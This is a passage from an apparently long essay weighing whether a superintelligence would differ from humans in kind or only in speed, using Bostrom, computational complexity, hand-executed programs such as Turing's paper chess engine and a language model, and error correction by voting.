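An experiment on teaching would bear most directly on the disagreement with Bostrom. A machine that had discovered a theory whose predictions keep succeeding would teach it to people and to several other machines of different designs. The learners would then have to solve new problems without consulting the teacher, and the people would get as much time and paper as they liked. If the people improved steadily, however slowly, that would support Deutsch. If the machines learned the theory but people always stopped improving at the same point, whoever taught them and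 however long they tried, that would be good evidence of a concept people can't form. Deutsch could still answer that a better teacher might succeed, but this would become less convincing with each failure.

A mind that could create some explanations but never others would be evidence against the jump to universality, the idea that the ability to explain arrives all at once. Patel suggested that a cat might be such a mind. A cat that has never seen it done will climb onto a counter and jump at a door handle to open the door, which looks like testing a theory. Deutsch replied that cats inherit very sophisticated programs for dealing with places they have never seen, so jumping at a handle needn't be creative. When Pinker called ChatGPT's poem about electrons creative, Deutsch answered that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

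He may be right in both cases. But such cases are evidence only if people agree beforehand on what counts as creating an explanation. Otherwise a defender of the jump could attribute every partial success to a clever program and every human failure to a lack of interest.

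## What a practical limit is

Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand eventually. Bostrom's is about what minds can achieve with finite memory and "in reasonable time", and he doesn't say how much time is reasonable. In practice, one person can't finish a task that takes 100 years or one that takes longer than the universe has existed. A few assistants or a better computer might be enough for the first task, but nothing would be enough for the second.

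### Hassabis and LeCun on brains as Turing machines

The public quarrel between Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun in December 2025 involved the same ambiguity. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he said human brains and AI models are "approximate Turing Machines" that could in theory learn anything computable.

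In *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)*, the blogger vinidlidoo takes "approximate" to mean that brains and models are finite and have deadlines. He or she suggests that finite systems should be good enough for the problems people care about, "provided we get efficiency right".

LeCun's answer to Hassabis was also about efficiency. According to a news story on the investment platform Webull, he called the disagreement largely semantic and conceded that the human brain is Turing complete in theory. But he said the brain is highly inefficient for most computational problems under real-world constraints, so we can infer little from its universality about what people can do.

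This is close to Bostrom's note 14, but LeCun uses it to argue that people are less general than they think, while Bostrom uses it to argue that something could be better than people. Hassabis had already accepted that Magnus Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move. He found it more impressive that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all. That is a good reason to call human intelligence general, but it doesn't show how inefficient people are. People can make up for being ten times too slow by working ten times longer or finding nine helpers, but they couldn't find enough time or helpers to make up for being 10¹⁰⁰ times too slow.

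### Grades of practical impossibility

"Practically impossible" can mean at least four things, depending on which resource runs out. The table gives an example of each, for people who carry out one step of a known procedure every ten seconds.

| The task is beyond | Example of the resource | Steps available | Steps if the workers ran a million times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a sensible budget | one person's paid working year of 2,000 hours | 7 × 10⁵ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
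| a human life | one person for 80 years without sleep | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| a civilisation's lifetime | eight billion people for 10,000 years | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| the resources of the universe | Lloyd's estimate of all operations so far | 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |

The budget is the least definite of these limits because it depends on what the answer is worth. A government might pay for a million working years to win a war, but not to answer a trivial question. The civilisation's limit assumes that people can divide the work perfectly and pass it on to their descendants without loss. Only the universe's limit stays the same when the workers speed up.

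### Turing's paper chess program

Turing gave an early example of what it takes to carry out a program by hand. In a discussion of chess computers, reproduced in the online collection *Turing Sources*, he described laying down definite rules of play and then obeying them, which he called "programming oneself as a chess machine". He said anyone could do it with a board, chessmen and perhaps pencil and paper.

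Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote rules for playing chess in 1948, when no machine could run them. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. A position earns more points if, for example, the player's pieces can move freely, the pawns have advanced or the king is safe. The player looks a few moves ahead, follows any captures until no more are possible, and chooses the move that leads to the best score.

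In Manchester in 1952, Turing followed these rules by hand against a colleague, Alick Glennie. The program lost on move 29, when it took a pawn and blundered its queen.

The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and Frederic Friedel, who worked on a reconstruction of the program, give two figures for Turing's speed in *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"* (2017). They first write that he needed more than half an hour for each move and later that he took 15 to 20 minutes. History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper* gives the longer figure in almost the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation. At these speeds, the game required between 7 and 15 hours of arithmetic, or a little more.

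A modern computer applies the same rules in less than five milliseconds a move. That makes it at least 180,000 times as fast as Turing if he took 15 minutes a move, and at least 360,000 times as fast if he took half an hour.

Even these ratios probably make hand execution look faster than it is, because Turing took shortcuts. When the software company ChessBase programmed his rules in 2004, the program's moves differed from his recorded ones in ten places, starting with the first, where Turing had moved the pawn in front of his king two squares. The rules add 0.2 points for each square a pawn advances. To account for danger to the king, they deduct the square root of the number of squares a queen could move to from the king's position.

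| First move | For the pawn | For the king's safety | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two squares | + 0.4 | − √2, or about − 1.4 | − 1.0 |
| One square | + 0.2 | − √1, or − 1 | − 0.8 |

The shorter move is better by 0.2 points. ChessBase's programmer, Mathias Feist, thinks Turing never calculated it, because any chess player can see that the king is in no danger yet. Turing was using his own knowledge of chess to save time. A clerk who knew nothing about the game would have had to score all 20 legal first moves.

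A mind a million times faster than Turing's could have worked out each move by hand in about two milliseconds, which in this case would be fast enough to keep pace with a modern computer.

### A language model on paper

Modern AI programs are far larger. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model uses 49 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. For a person who takes ten seconds over each operation, one token requires

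10¹¹ × 10 seconds = 10¹² seconds,

or about 32,000 years.

| Who does the arithmetic | One token | An answer of 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 32,000 years | 32 million years |
| One mind a million times faster | 12 days | 32 years |
| Eight billion people in perfect parallel | 2 minutes | 35 hours |

These figures are optimistic. They assume that nobody sleeps or makes a mistake, and that ten seconds is long enough to find two numbers, multiply or add them and write down the result. They leave out the paper and some of the work of consulting the earlier text, which grows as the answer gets longer. With three digits for each parameter and 1,500 digits on a sheet, as in Turing's example of the clerk, the parameters would fill 98 million sheets, a stack nearly ten kilometres high. At $20 an hour, the wages for a single token would come to more than $5 billion.

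The estimate of two minutes for all humankind is too optimistic even if the helpers coordinate perfectly, because much of the work has to happen in order. Language models pass each token through a series of layers, and each layer depends on the results of the one before. Suppose the model has 60 layers and each contains just one sum of 4,096 products. People can do all the multiplications at once, in ten seconds. But they have to add the products in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on for 12 rounds, which takes another two minutes. All 60 layers then take over two hours, however many people help. Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to divide among parallel workers.

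Twelve days would pass on a wall clock, but the fast mind would experience 32,000 years of multiplication and addition. It couldn't use an ordinary pencil, because a hand can't move a million times faster than ours. Bostrom suggests that such a mind would prefer to work with digital objects, so its paper would have to be virtual.

If it has virtual paper, though, it already has a computer. Bostrom mentions in a note a brain emulation that needs 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second at normal speed. A millionfold speed-up raises this to 1.4 × 10²⁷, and hardware that fast could produce about 10¹⁶ of the model's tokens a second if it ran the model directly. A sensible mind would therefore write a program or build a separate machine, as people have done, rather than spend 12 days on one token. But that would be indirect reach, and Bostrom's claim is about direct reach. The 12-day estimate applies to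 minds that execute programs themselves, which is the ability the reduction argument relies on.

### How large a gap Bostrom's claim needs

Bostrom's claim holds for one unaided person if there is a problem that would take that person longer than a lifetime to solve. Computing one token of the language model's output by hand is such a problem, since 80 years of work would complete about a four-hundredth of it. For the claim to hold for humankind as a whole, there must be a problem that would take longer to solve than a civilisation lasts, or at least longer than anyone would have a use for the answer.

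A mind that runs a million times faster than a human's can do 80 million years of human thinking in an 80-year life. A problem would take it more than a lifetime only if the same mind at human speed would need more than 80 million years.

These requirements apply to Bostrom's own example. Einstein spent about eight years on general relativity, completing it in 1915. If a person with an IQ of 85 would need more than ten times as long, they could not find the theory in a lifetime. For the same person to fail when running a million times faster for 80 years, they would have to need more than ten *million* times as long as Einstein. Bostrom doesn't say how many times longer the person would need. A factor of ten is easy to believe, so his example is convincing for ordinary people, but it is much less convincing for a speed superintelligence unless the person would never find the theory at all.

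Faster hardware makes the requirement stricter still. Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence sets no upper limit, and his notes mention an "ultimate laptop" that could in theory run an emulation at 3.8 × 10²⁹ times human speed. The figure comes from basic physics, and nobody knows how to build such a device. But a mind that ran on it for 80 years could carry out about 10³⁸ hand steps, far more than the civilisation in the table. For Bostrom's claim to hold at every speed that physics allows, there must be problems that take even more steps than this or problems that the lesser mind would never solve.

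Blind search easily runs into such problems, because Levin's method can need more than 10¹²⁰ operations to reach a program of 400 bits. But people don't search blindly, and nobody knows how long an ordinary person with unlimited patience would take to find a theory like Einstein's. So Bostrom's claim holds for unaided individuals who have to work through very long procedures, but it is still uncertain for fast minds that have to discover something.

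### Whether the difference is only a matter of degree

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still object that a practical difference isn't a difference of quality. *Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as doing things that humans "just can't in practice". The objector would say that if humans can't do these things because it would take them 32,000 years, the better mind merely has more of something that humans also have.

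For Turing's chess program, the objection is right. Kasparov thinks the reconstructed version could beat most amateurs if it had five seconds for each move. That is at least a thousand times as long as the computer needs for Turing's calculation, and the program would presumably use the extra time to look further ahead. Doing a thousand times as much work by hand would have taken Turing between ten days and three weeks per move, without sleep. Kasparov wasn't reporting a test, but it is plausible that more calculation with the same rules would turn a weak player into a fairly good one, and there would be no reason to credit the stronger player with a different quality of mind.

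But a mind can be slower on every task by a different factor each time, and the uniform speed-up test requires the factor to be the same for all of them. The mind that compared every name with every other was much further behind its rival at finding the repeated name than at adding digits. Both gaps were matters of degree, but no single speed-up would have made it equal to its rival on both tasks.

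Bostrom gives another example of a difference of degree that matters. He thinks that minds with larger working memories might intuitively grasp complex relationships that people handle only by "plodding calculation". People find it very hard to learn a category from examples if its shortest definition combines even three or four conditions, such as "red and not square, or large". With paper, a person can still apply a definition with 100 conditions by checking them one at a time, which takes about 17 minutes per object at ten seconds per condition. But if a longer piece of reasoning uses the category 10,000 times, the checking takes nearly four months without a break, and a theory built from several such categories could easily take longer than a lifetime. A mind that recognised the category at a glance would spend very little time on this step.

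The objection also leads to an implausible conclusion if it applies to every universal system. If we could train Bostrom's gifted chimpanzee to implement a Turing machine, it could in theory run the program of a human mind, so the difference between us and chimpanzees would also be "only a matter of degree". An objector can accept this and stop using the word "quality". That would make little difference to Bostrom, because a gap as large as the one between us and chimpanzees would have the same consequences whatever we called it.

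Large differences of degree can also produce all-or-nothing differences in results. The person who spends 80 years on a four-hundredth of a token has no readable part of an answer at the end. If the model has 60 layers of equal size, they are still working through the first.

The objection is more damaging where better tools can remove the limit. Since 1952, computers have cut the time for one of Turing's chess moves from many minutes to a few milliseconds, although people's minds are much the same. If a quality superintelligence had only that much of an advantage, people could match its results by buying hardware. Bostrom could rightly answer that this uses their indirect reach, but his claim would then apply only to people who hadn't yet bought the hardware. A problem would stay out of reach whatever people built only if every possible method of solving it needed more than 10¹²⁰ operations.

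## Computational complexity and the limits of extra speed

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory are needed to solve problems. The older theory of Turing and Church deals only with whether a machine could ever finish. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) argues that people usually need to know whether solving a problem is feasible, since almost every problem they want to solve is computable. The gaps between feasible and infeasible are usually so vast, he writes, that we have to consider them differences of quality as well as quantity, as with the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

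### Polynomial and exponential growth

The running time of a method is the number of steps it takes as a function of the size of the problem, *n*. For sorting, *n* might be the number of names, and for multiplication, the number of digits. Problems of the same size can differ in difficulty, so theorists usually count the steps for the hardest one. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about *n*² steps, because each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. Finding the right setting of *n* on-off switches by trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and each extra switch doubles that number.

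A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is exponential if adding one to *n* multiplies the running time by a constant above 1, as with 2ⁿ. Theorists call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. Aaronson admits that these labels can be misleading, since a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but people rarely come across such methods. The distinction also holds across most types of machine. Giving a Turing machine a second tape can change the power of *n*, but it can't make an exponential method polynomial.

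Extra speed helps the two kinds of method very differently. In the table, *n*! is the number of ways to order *n* things.

| Steps the method needs | Largest *n* with 10¹² steps | Largest *n* with a million times as many steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| *n*³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 |
| *n*! | 14 | 19 |

A millionfold speed-up lets a method that takes *n*³ steps handle problems 100 times as large in the same time. For a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, it adds only about 20 to *n*, because each increase of 1 doubles the work and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million.

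A better method can save far more time than a faster machine. For a problem of size *n* = 100, an *n*³ method takes 10⁶ steps and a 2ⁿ method takes about 10³⁰. At a million steps a second, the first finishes in one second and the second in 40 quadrillion years. If the second method ran a million times faster, it would still need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

Two minds that use these methods fail the uniform speed-up test badly. The slower mind needs about the same time as the faster one when *n* is 10, about 130 times as long when *n* is 20, and 9 billion times as long when *n* is 50. A millionfold speed-up would let the slower mind keep up to *n* = 35.

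Computer scientists have found improvements of this size. Suppose someone wants to arrange 100 words in alphabetical order as a branching tree. A reader starts at one word and goes left or right at each step, depending on whether the word they want comes earlier or later in the alphabet, until they find it. The best tree puts common words near the start, but there are about 9 × 10⁵⁶ trees to choose from. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, describe how Donald Knuth reduced finding the best tree from an exponential task to a cubic one in 1971. His approach, called dynamic programming, records the best tree for every short run of neighbouring words and uses these records to find the best trees for longer runs.

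For 100 words, a simple version of this method involves 171,700 choices. A person who spent ten seconds on each would finish in 20 days. A mind on Bostrom's "ultimate laptop", running 3.8 × 10²⁹ times faster than a human, would need about 7 × 10²⁰ years to go through all the trees, spending ten seconds of its own time on each. So for some tasks, no physically possible speed can replace a good method. But a mind that fast would also have an enormous amount of time to think, and might well discover Knuth's method itself.

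### P and NP

P is the class of problems that some polynomial method can solve. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions some polynomial method can check. Large Sudoku puzzles are in NP, since anyone can quickly check a completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. If the answer is yes, anyone who can check solutions efficiently can also find them efficiently. Aaronson compares this to everyone who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one.

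Gödel raised the question in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Turing and Church had shown that no method can always tell whether a statement has a proof. But a machine can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by trying every string up to that length. For 1,000 symbols, it would have to try more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, even with an alphabet of two symbols. Gödel asked whether a much faster method might exist. If the time grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², he wrote, machines could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

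Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has published an accepted proof. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, November 2026) still described the question as unsolved. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished results, but such talk is not evidence for either answer.

P and NP classify problems rather than minds. A problem is in P if an efficient method for solving it exists, even if nobody knows the method. A person who knows the method may still be unable to use it without help. Aaronson doubts that humans can efficiently solve every problem in P. They could work through the methods with pencil and paper, but he asks why paper should count as part of a person's ability if a computer doesn't. The same doubt applies to a person executing a language model by hand.

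A proof that P equals NP would help the reduction argument if it provided a practical algorithm. Anyone with the algorithm could quickly find any solution they could quickly check, so a better mind would have much less of an advantage at finding solutions. It could still be better at judging things that have no quick check. If P and NP are different, some problems are hard for every mind, but we can't infer from this which mind would do better on the rest.

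### The time hierarchy theorem

Theorists can't yet prove that P and NP are different, but Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that more time allows a machine to solve more problems. Their time hierarchy theorem states that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, such as *n*³ compared with *n*², then there are problems that a machine can solve within the larger limit but not within the smaller one. The proof resembles Turing's proof that no program can predict whether every program will halt. In outline:

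1. Write a program D that takes the text of any other program as its input. Let *n* be the length of that text.
2. D runs the other program on its own text for up to *n*² steps.
3. If the program answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes".

D has some extra work to do, but for long enough texts it finishes within *n*³ steps. Suppose a program Q gave the same answers as D but never took more than *n*² steps. When D receives Q's text, it gives the opposite of Q's answer, which contradicts the assumption. (If Q's text is too short, adding lines that do nothing makes it long enough.) So no program can give the same answers as D within *n*² steps.

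Minds whose time budgets grow at different rates can therefore solve different classes of problems. A mind that spends up to *n*³ hours on a problem of size *n* can solve some problems that no mind limited to *n*² hours can solve, however good its program. The theorem doesn't separate two minds when one is just a million times faster, because a budget of a million times *n*² still grows in proportion to *n*².

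Defenders of the reduction argument can accept all this, because the theorem is about time. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who expects quality to make up for any shortage of time, because no insight will let a mind do D's job within the smaller limit.

### Lookup tables and finite minds

Aaronson uses a giant table of conversations, much like Block's, to show how little we learn about minds from computability. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table of all such conversations would be finite, so a machine could in principle follow it, although the number of possible conversations has about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits. Someone who thinks that no machine could pass for a person in conversation therefore has to argue that the machine would need too much time or memory, or that nobody could write the program.

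The reduction argument gains equally little from computability, because a table like this exists for every finite mind, brilliant or stupid.

According to Aaronson, many of Searle's critics argued that a compact, efficient program would be a different matter. To explain how it conversed so well with so little memory, we would have to suppose that it contained concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to say that efficiency decides whether a program is conscious. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program might exist even if finding it took exponential resources.

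### What a mind knows and what it can derive

No real mind knows everything that follows from the facts it knows. Somebody can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, and can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem. Philosophers who write formal theories of knowledge nevertheless often assume that a mind knows all the consequences of what it knows, a property they call logical omniscience.

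Aaronson discusses a simpler example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people could work out fairly easily whether 43 × 37 is 1,591, for instance by calculating 40² − 3². Far fewer could quickly find the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same information. Aaronson suggests that knowledge often consists of having a method that answers a family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring.

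He applies the same idea to large prime numbers. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also names exactly one number, and anybody could write a program guaranteed to find it. Yet mathematicians wouldn't say they knew this larger prime. In the same way, Bostrom's person with an IQ of 85 doesn't know general relativity just because some procedure would eventually produce it.

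Part of the skill is noticing which family a question belongs to. Deciding whether a large number has factors other than itself and 1 is hard for people in general, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can answer at once. People also see immediately that 1,001 pigeons can't each have one of 1,000 holes to themselves, which is an example of the pigeonhole principle. But Aaronson says that a standard solving program, given this problem as a long logical formula, starts trying arrangements of pigeons and never comes close to finishing.

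Researchers have proved that large classes of methods need exponential time on this problem. This result is stronger evidence than the invented minds and their dominoes because it is a theorem about methods people use. A program that could count would solve the problem easily, so the theorem doesn't show that machines in general can't find the pattern.

### Better methods compared with faster hardware

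The history of computing gives some idea of how much methods contribute in practice. The best-known figures come from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's council of science and technology advisers (PCAST). *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011) quotes the report's main example, which comes from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. He considered a production planning problem solved by linear programming, which finds the best quantities to produce when materials, labour and other resources are limited. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times.

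Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000. Better algorithms accounted for the other factor, about 43,000, according to insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011). If the two factors are independent, 1988 methods would have needed about a month on 2003 computers, while 2003 methods would have needed about 17 hours on 1988 computers.

Sherry and Thompson point out that this is only one example, and that progress on other problems may have been quite different. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for methods that give exact answers, and grouped the methods into 113 families, each for one problem. They counted a method as an improvement if it reduced how fast the worst-case running time grows with the size of the input. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average,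 typically because a polynomial method had replaced an exponential one.

The value of a better method also depends on the size of the problem. When *n* was a thousand, only 18% of families had improved faster than hardware, but this rose to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those sizes, and improved faster than hardware only when *n* reached about a trillion.

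Hardware improved fairly smoothly, while methods improved in large, infrequent jumps. This fits the suggestion in *Superintelligence 5* that gains in quality can make some tasks suddenly easy. But it is only indirect evidence about minds, because communities of researchers found these methods over several decades, using ever better computers. The figures measure how much a good method helps once someone has it, but not how much sooner a better mind would have found it.

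Worst-case step counts could exaggerate the gains from newer algorithms if those algorithms took many more steps on problems of ordinary size. Some do, such as the fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices, which have such huge overheads that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked the families of algorithms for which they could reconstruct the number of steps and found that such overheads were the exception.

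For some of the families that never improved, people may already have the best possible method, in which case a superintelligence could improve only the hardware.

### Hard problems as a cap on superintelligence

Some critics of Bostrom conclude from results like these that a superintelligence wouldn't be very far ahead of us. The essayist Gwern presents their argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and then argues against it. He attributes it mainly to the technology writer Ramez Naam. According to the argument, most tasks that matter are in hard classes, so any mind can solve only small instances of them. The best mind would solve slightly larger instances than its rivals, gain slightly more from doing so, and change the world only slightly. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, also thinks complexity is a better guide to what AI can do than intuitions about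 intelligence are.

The argument works for some problems. If the best available method takes 2ⁿ steps, a mind with a million times our computing power could handle 59 switches where we can handle 39. Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching without any clues, takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, but this only doubles the number of switches the searcher can handle. Playing chess perfectly on an *n* × *n* board provably takes exponential time if there is no limit on the length of games, so no mind will find an efficient way to do it on boards of every size.

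An internal model at the AI company Anthropic may recently have proved another limit, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The proof concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 table, each has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have an efficient shortcut for the determinant, but if the proof is correct, no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps.

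According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, OpenAI published its own proof about six hours later. A proof-checking program had accepted Anthropic's proof, but the company said no human mathematician had checked it. If that proof is correct, the limit applies to superintelligent machines as well as to humans.

Most claims that a problem is hard have much weaker support. They rest on nobody having found a good method, and a quality superintelligence would presumably be better than we are at finding methods. The 3-SAT problem shows why relying on such claims may be unsafe. The task is to decide whether the statements in a list can each be set to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold, where each condition involves three of the statements. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that solving it takes exponential time. *Another AI Breakthrough*, a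 blog post that relies partly on an explanation by Claude, reports that OpenAI now claims a faster method. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams were to review the claim, so it isn't yet an established result.

Even a method that is slower than polynomial can considerably raise the largest problem size a solver can handle. For example, if the work grew as 2 to the power √*n*, a millionfold speed-up would take a solver from *n* = 1,600 to *n* = 3,600. If the work grew as 2 to the power *n*, the same speed-up would add only about 20 to *n*.

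Computational irreducibility sets another kind of limit. Wolfram calls a process irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by following it step by step. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a set of lecture notes, points out that machines with general intelligence would face such processes as humans do, and would have to live with uncertainty about them. The reduction argument is right for these processes, because only a faster mind could get the answer sooner. But it is usually very hard to prove that a process has no shortcut.

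### Approximate answers and changed problems

Naam's own calculation shows how much the argument for a cap assumes. He says that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability yields an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.) Gwern replies that the machine could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. The calculation also assumes fixed computing power, but a capable machine could obtain more.

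Gwern's more general objection is that worst-case results apply to exact answers for the hardest examples, which people seldom need. In the travelling salesman problem, the number of possible routes grows so fast that checking them all is infeasible even for 100 cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length, close enough that a delivery company would have little reason to look for a better one.

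People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker can do the job if somebody puts markings on the floor. Similarly, a mind that can't predict an irreducible process may be able to control it or avoid depending on it.

A small advantage on each task can also add up to a large one. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his best with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, and calculates that the program would win about 94% of games but 99.8% of five-game matches. Both players face the same astronomical number of possible games, and neither plays perfectly. Gwern quotes a similar argument from Aaronson, that even if P and NP are different, robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours.

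These replies are convincing against a general cap on intelligence, but complexity still matters. A commenter on *Complexity No Bar to AI*, an online discussion of Gwern's essay, calls complexity a decent heuristic for judging what is hard, especially when it measures the average difficulty of getting an approximate answer. Some problems seem hard on average as well as in the worst case. Modern cryptography depends on this, and an almost correct guess at a secret key is useless. A superintelligence might therefore be no more able than we are to break a well-designed code by calculation.

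It might still read the messages. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption without a mathematical breakthrough, such as intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, stealing keys and exploiting faults in software. A mind that thought of such a route would not need to solve the hard problem.

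## Errors in long computations done by hand

The estimate that a person would need 32,000 years to work out one token of a language model's answer assumes that the person never makes a mistake. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought that people are too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine, and therefore that a person cannot execute every program. Another commenter had emulated one in class and expected that even "a massive team of people" would have a hard time. Someone replied that if people fail at each mechanical step 5% of the time, they can do the computation in a form that resists such errors. This is true only for some kinds of mistake.

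### How errors accumulate

Suppose a clerk gets each step wrong with probability *p*, each slip is independent of the others, and any slip spoils the result. The chance of getting *n* steps right in a row is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A clerk who makes one error in 1,000 steps has a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%, of completing 10,000 steps correctly. The clerk has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without an error.

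Greater care raises the chance of success to 37% with one error in 10,000 steps, and to 90% with one in 100,000. Speed alone does not improve the chance, because a clerk who works ten times faster at the same error rate goes wrong ten times sooner. But a faster clerk can use the time saved to do each step more than once.

### Repeating each step

If the clerk does every step three times and keeps the majority answer, the work triples, but a step goes wrong only when at least two of the tries are wrong. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and the chance that all three are wrong is *p*³, which add up to slightly less than 3*p*². For *p* = 0.001, this is about three in a million, and the chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly rises from 0.005% to 97%.

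*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a more efficient rule, repeating each step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Every sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with the votes swapped, in which the right answer wins and which is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as likely. For a clerk who makes one error in 1,000 steps (*p* = 0.001), the odds in favour of the right answer are therefore 999ᵏ to 1.

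The table gives this clerk's chance of finishing without an error. The last column is roughly the number of operations in one token.

| Method | Tries per step | 10,000 steps | A million steps | 10¹¹ steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One try | 1 | 0.005% | almost none | almost none |
| Majority of three | 3 | 97% | 5% | almost none |
| Lead of two | about 2 | 99% | 37% | almost none |
| Lead of three | about 3 | 99.999% | 99.9% | almost none |
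| Lead of four | about 4 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 90% |

The lead the clerk needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so errors raise the estimated time for one token from 32,000 years to about 130,000. Someone with 80 years to live could not finish in either case.

The vote has to happen after every step or every few steps. If three clerks each worked through all 10,000 steps and compared only their final answers, the chance that at least two were right would be about six in a billion.

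### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

These figures assume that the clerk never miscounts the votes. If the clerk also miscounts once in 1,000 times, each step is about as likely to go wrong as it was with a single try, and the chance of success falls back to 0.005%.

John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably if all its parts sometimes failed, including the parts that corrected errors. He took up the question in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. His basic part was a "majority organ", which has three inputs and outputs whatever signal at least two of them carry. It malfunctions with probability ε.

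Suppose that the three inputs should agree, and that each is independently wrong with probability η. The output is then wrong with a probability of at most

ε + 3η²

The second term reflects the usual reduction in error from voting, and the first is the error added because the voter itself can fail. Von Neumann then imagined repeating the vote many times in a row. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles at a little more than ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error approaches 50%, and the output eventually has no connection to the input.

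The limit of 1/6 applies when all three inputs ought to agree, but in a real computation the inputs to a step usually differ. Von Neumann therefore used three copies of the machinery leading up to each step and put majority organs between the copies and the step. He proved that this controls errors if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time. Parts that fail 0.41% of the time give a final error of 2%. But he called the procedure impractical. Each further step in the longest chain roughly triples the number of parts, so a chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion times as many.

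Von Neumann's better method, multiplexing, sends each signal along a bundle of many lines and never merges them into one. Some components do the computing and others restore agreement within the bundle. If 10% of the lines are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, one round of restoring reduces this to about 2.8% and a second to about 0.2%. A large enough bundle can make the chance of overall failure as small as desired.

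Three clerks could do something similar by keeping separate notebooks. After each step, every clerk looks at all three answers and writes down the majority. If one clerk miscounts the votes, only that clerk's notebook is wrong, and the other two clerks will outvote it at the next step. Suppose each clerk makes one error in 1,000 calculations and one in 1,000 counts. Before each vote, each clerk's answer is wrong about 2 times in 1,000, so at least two answers are wrong about 12 times in a million. The team then has an 89% chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly.

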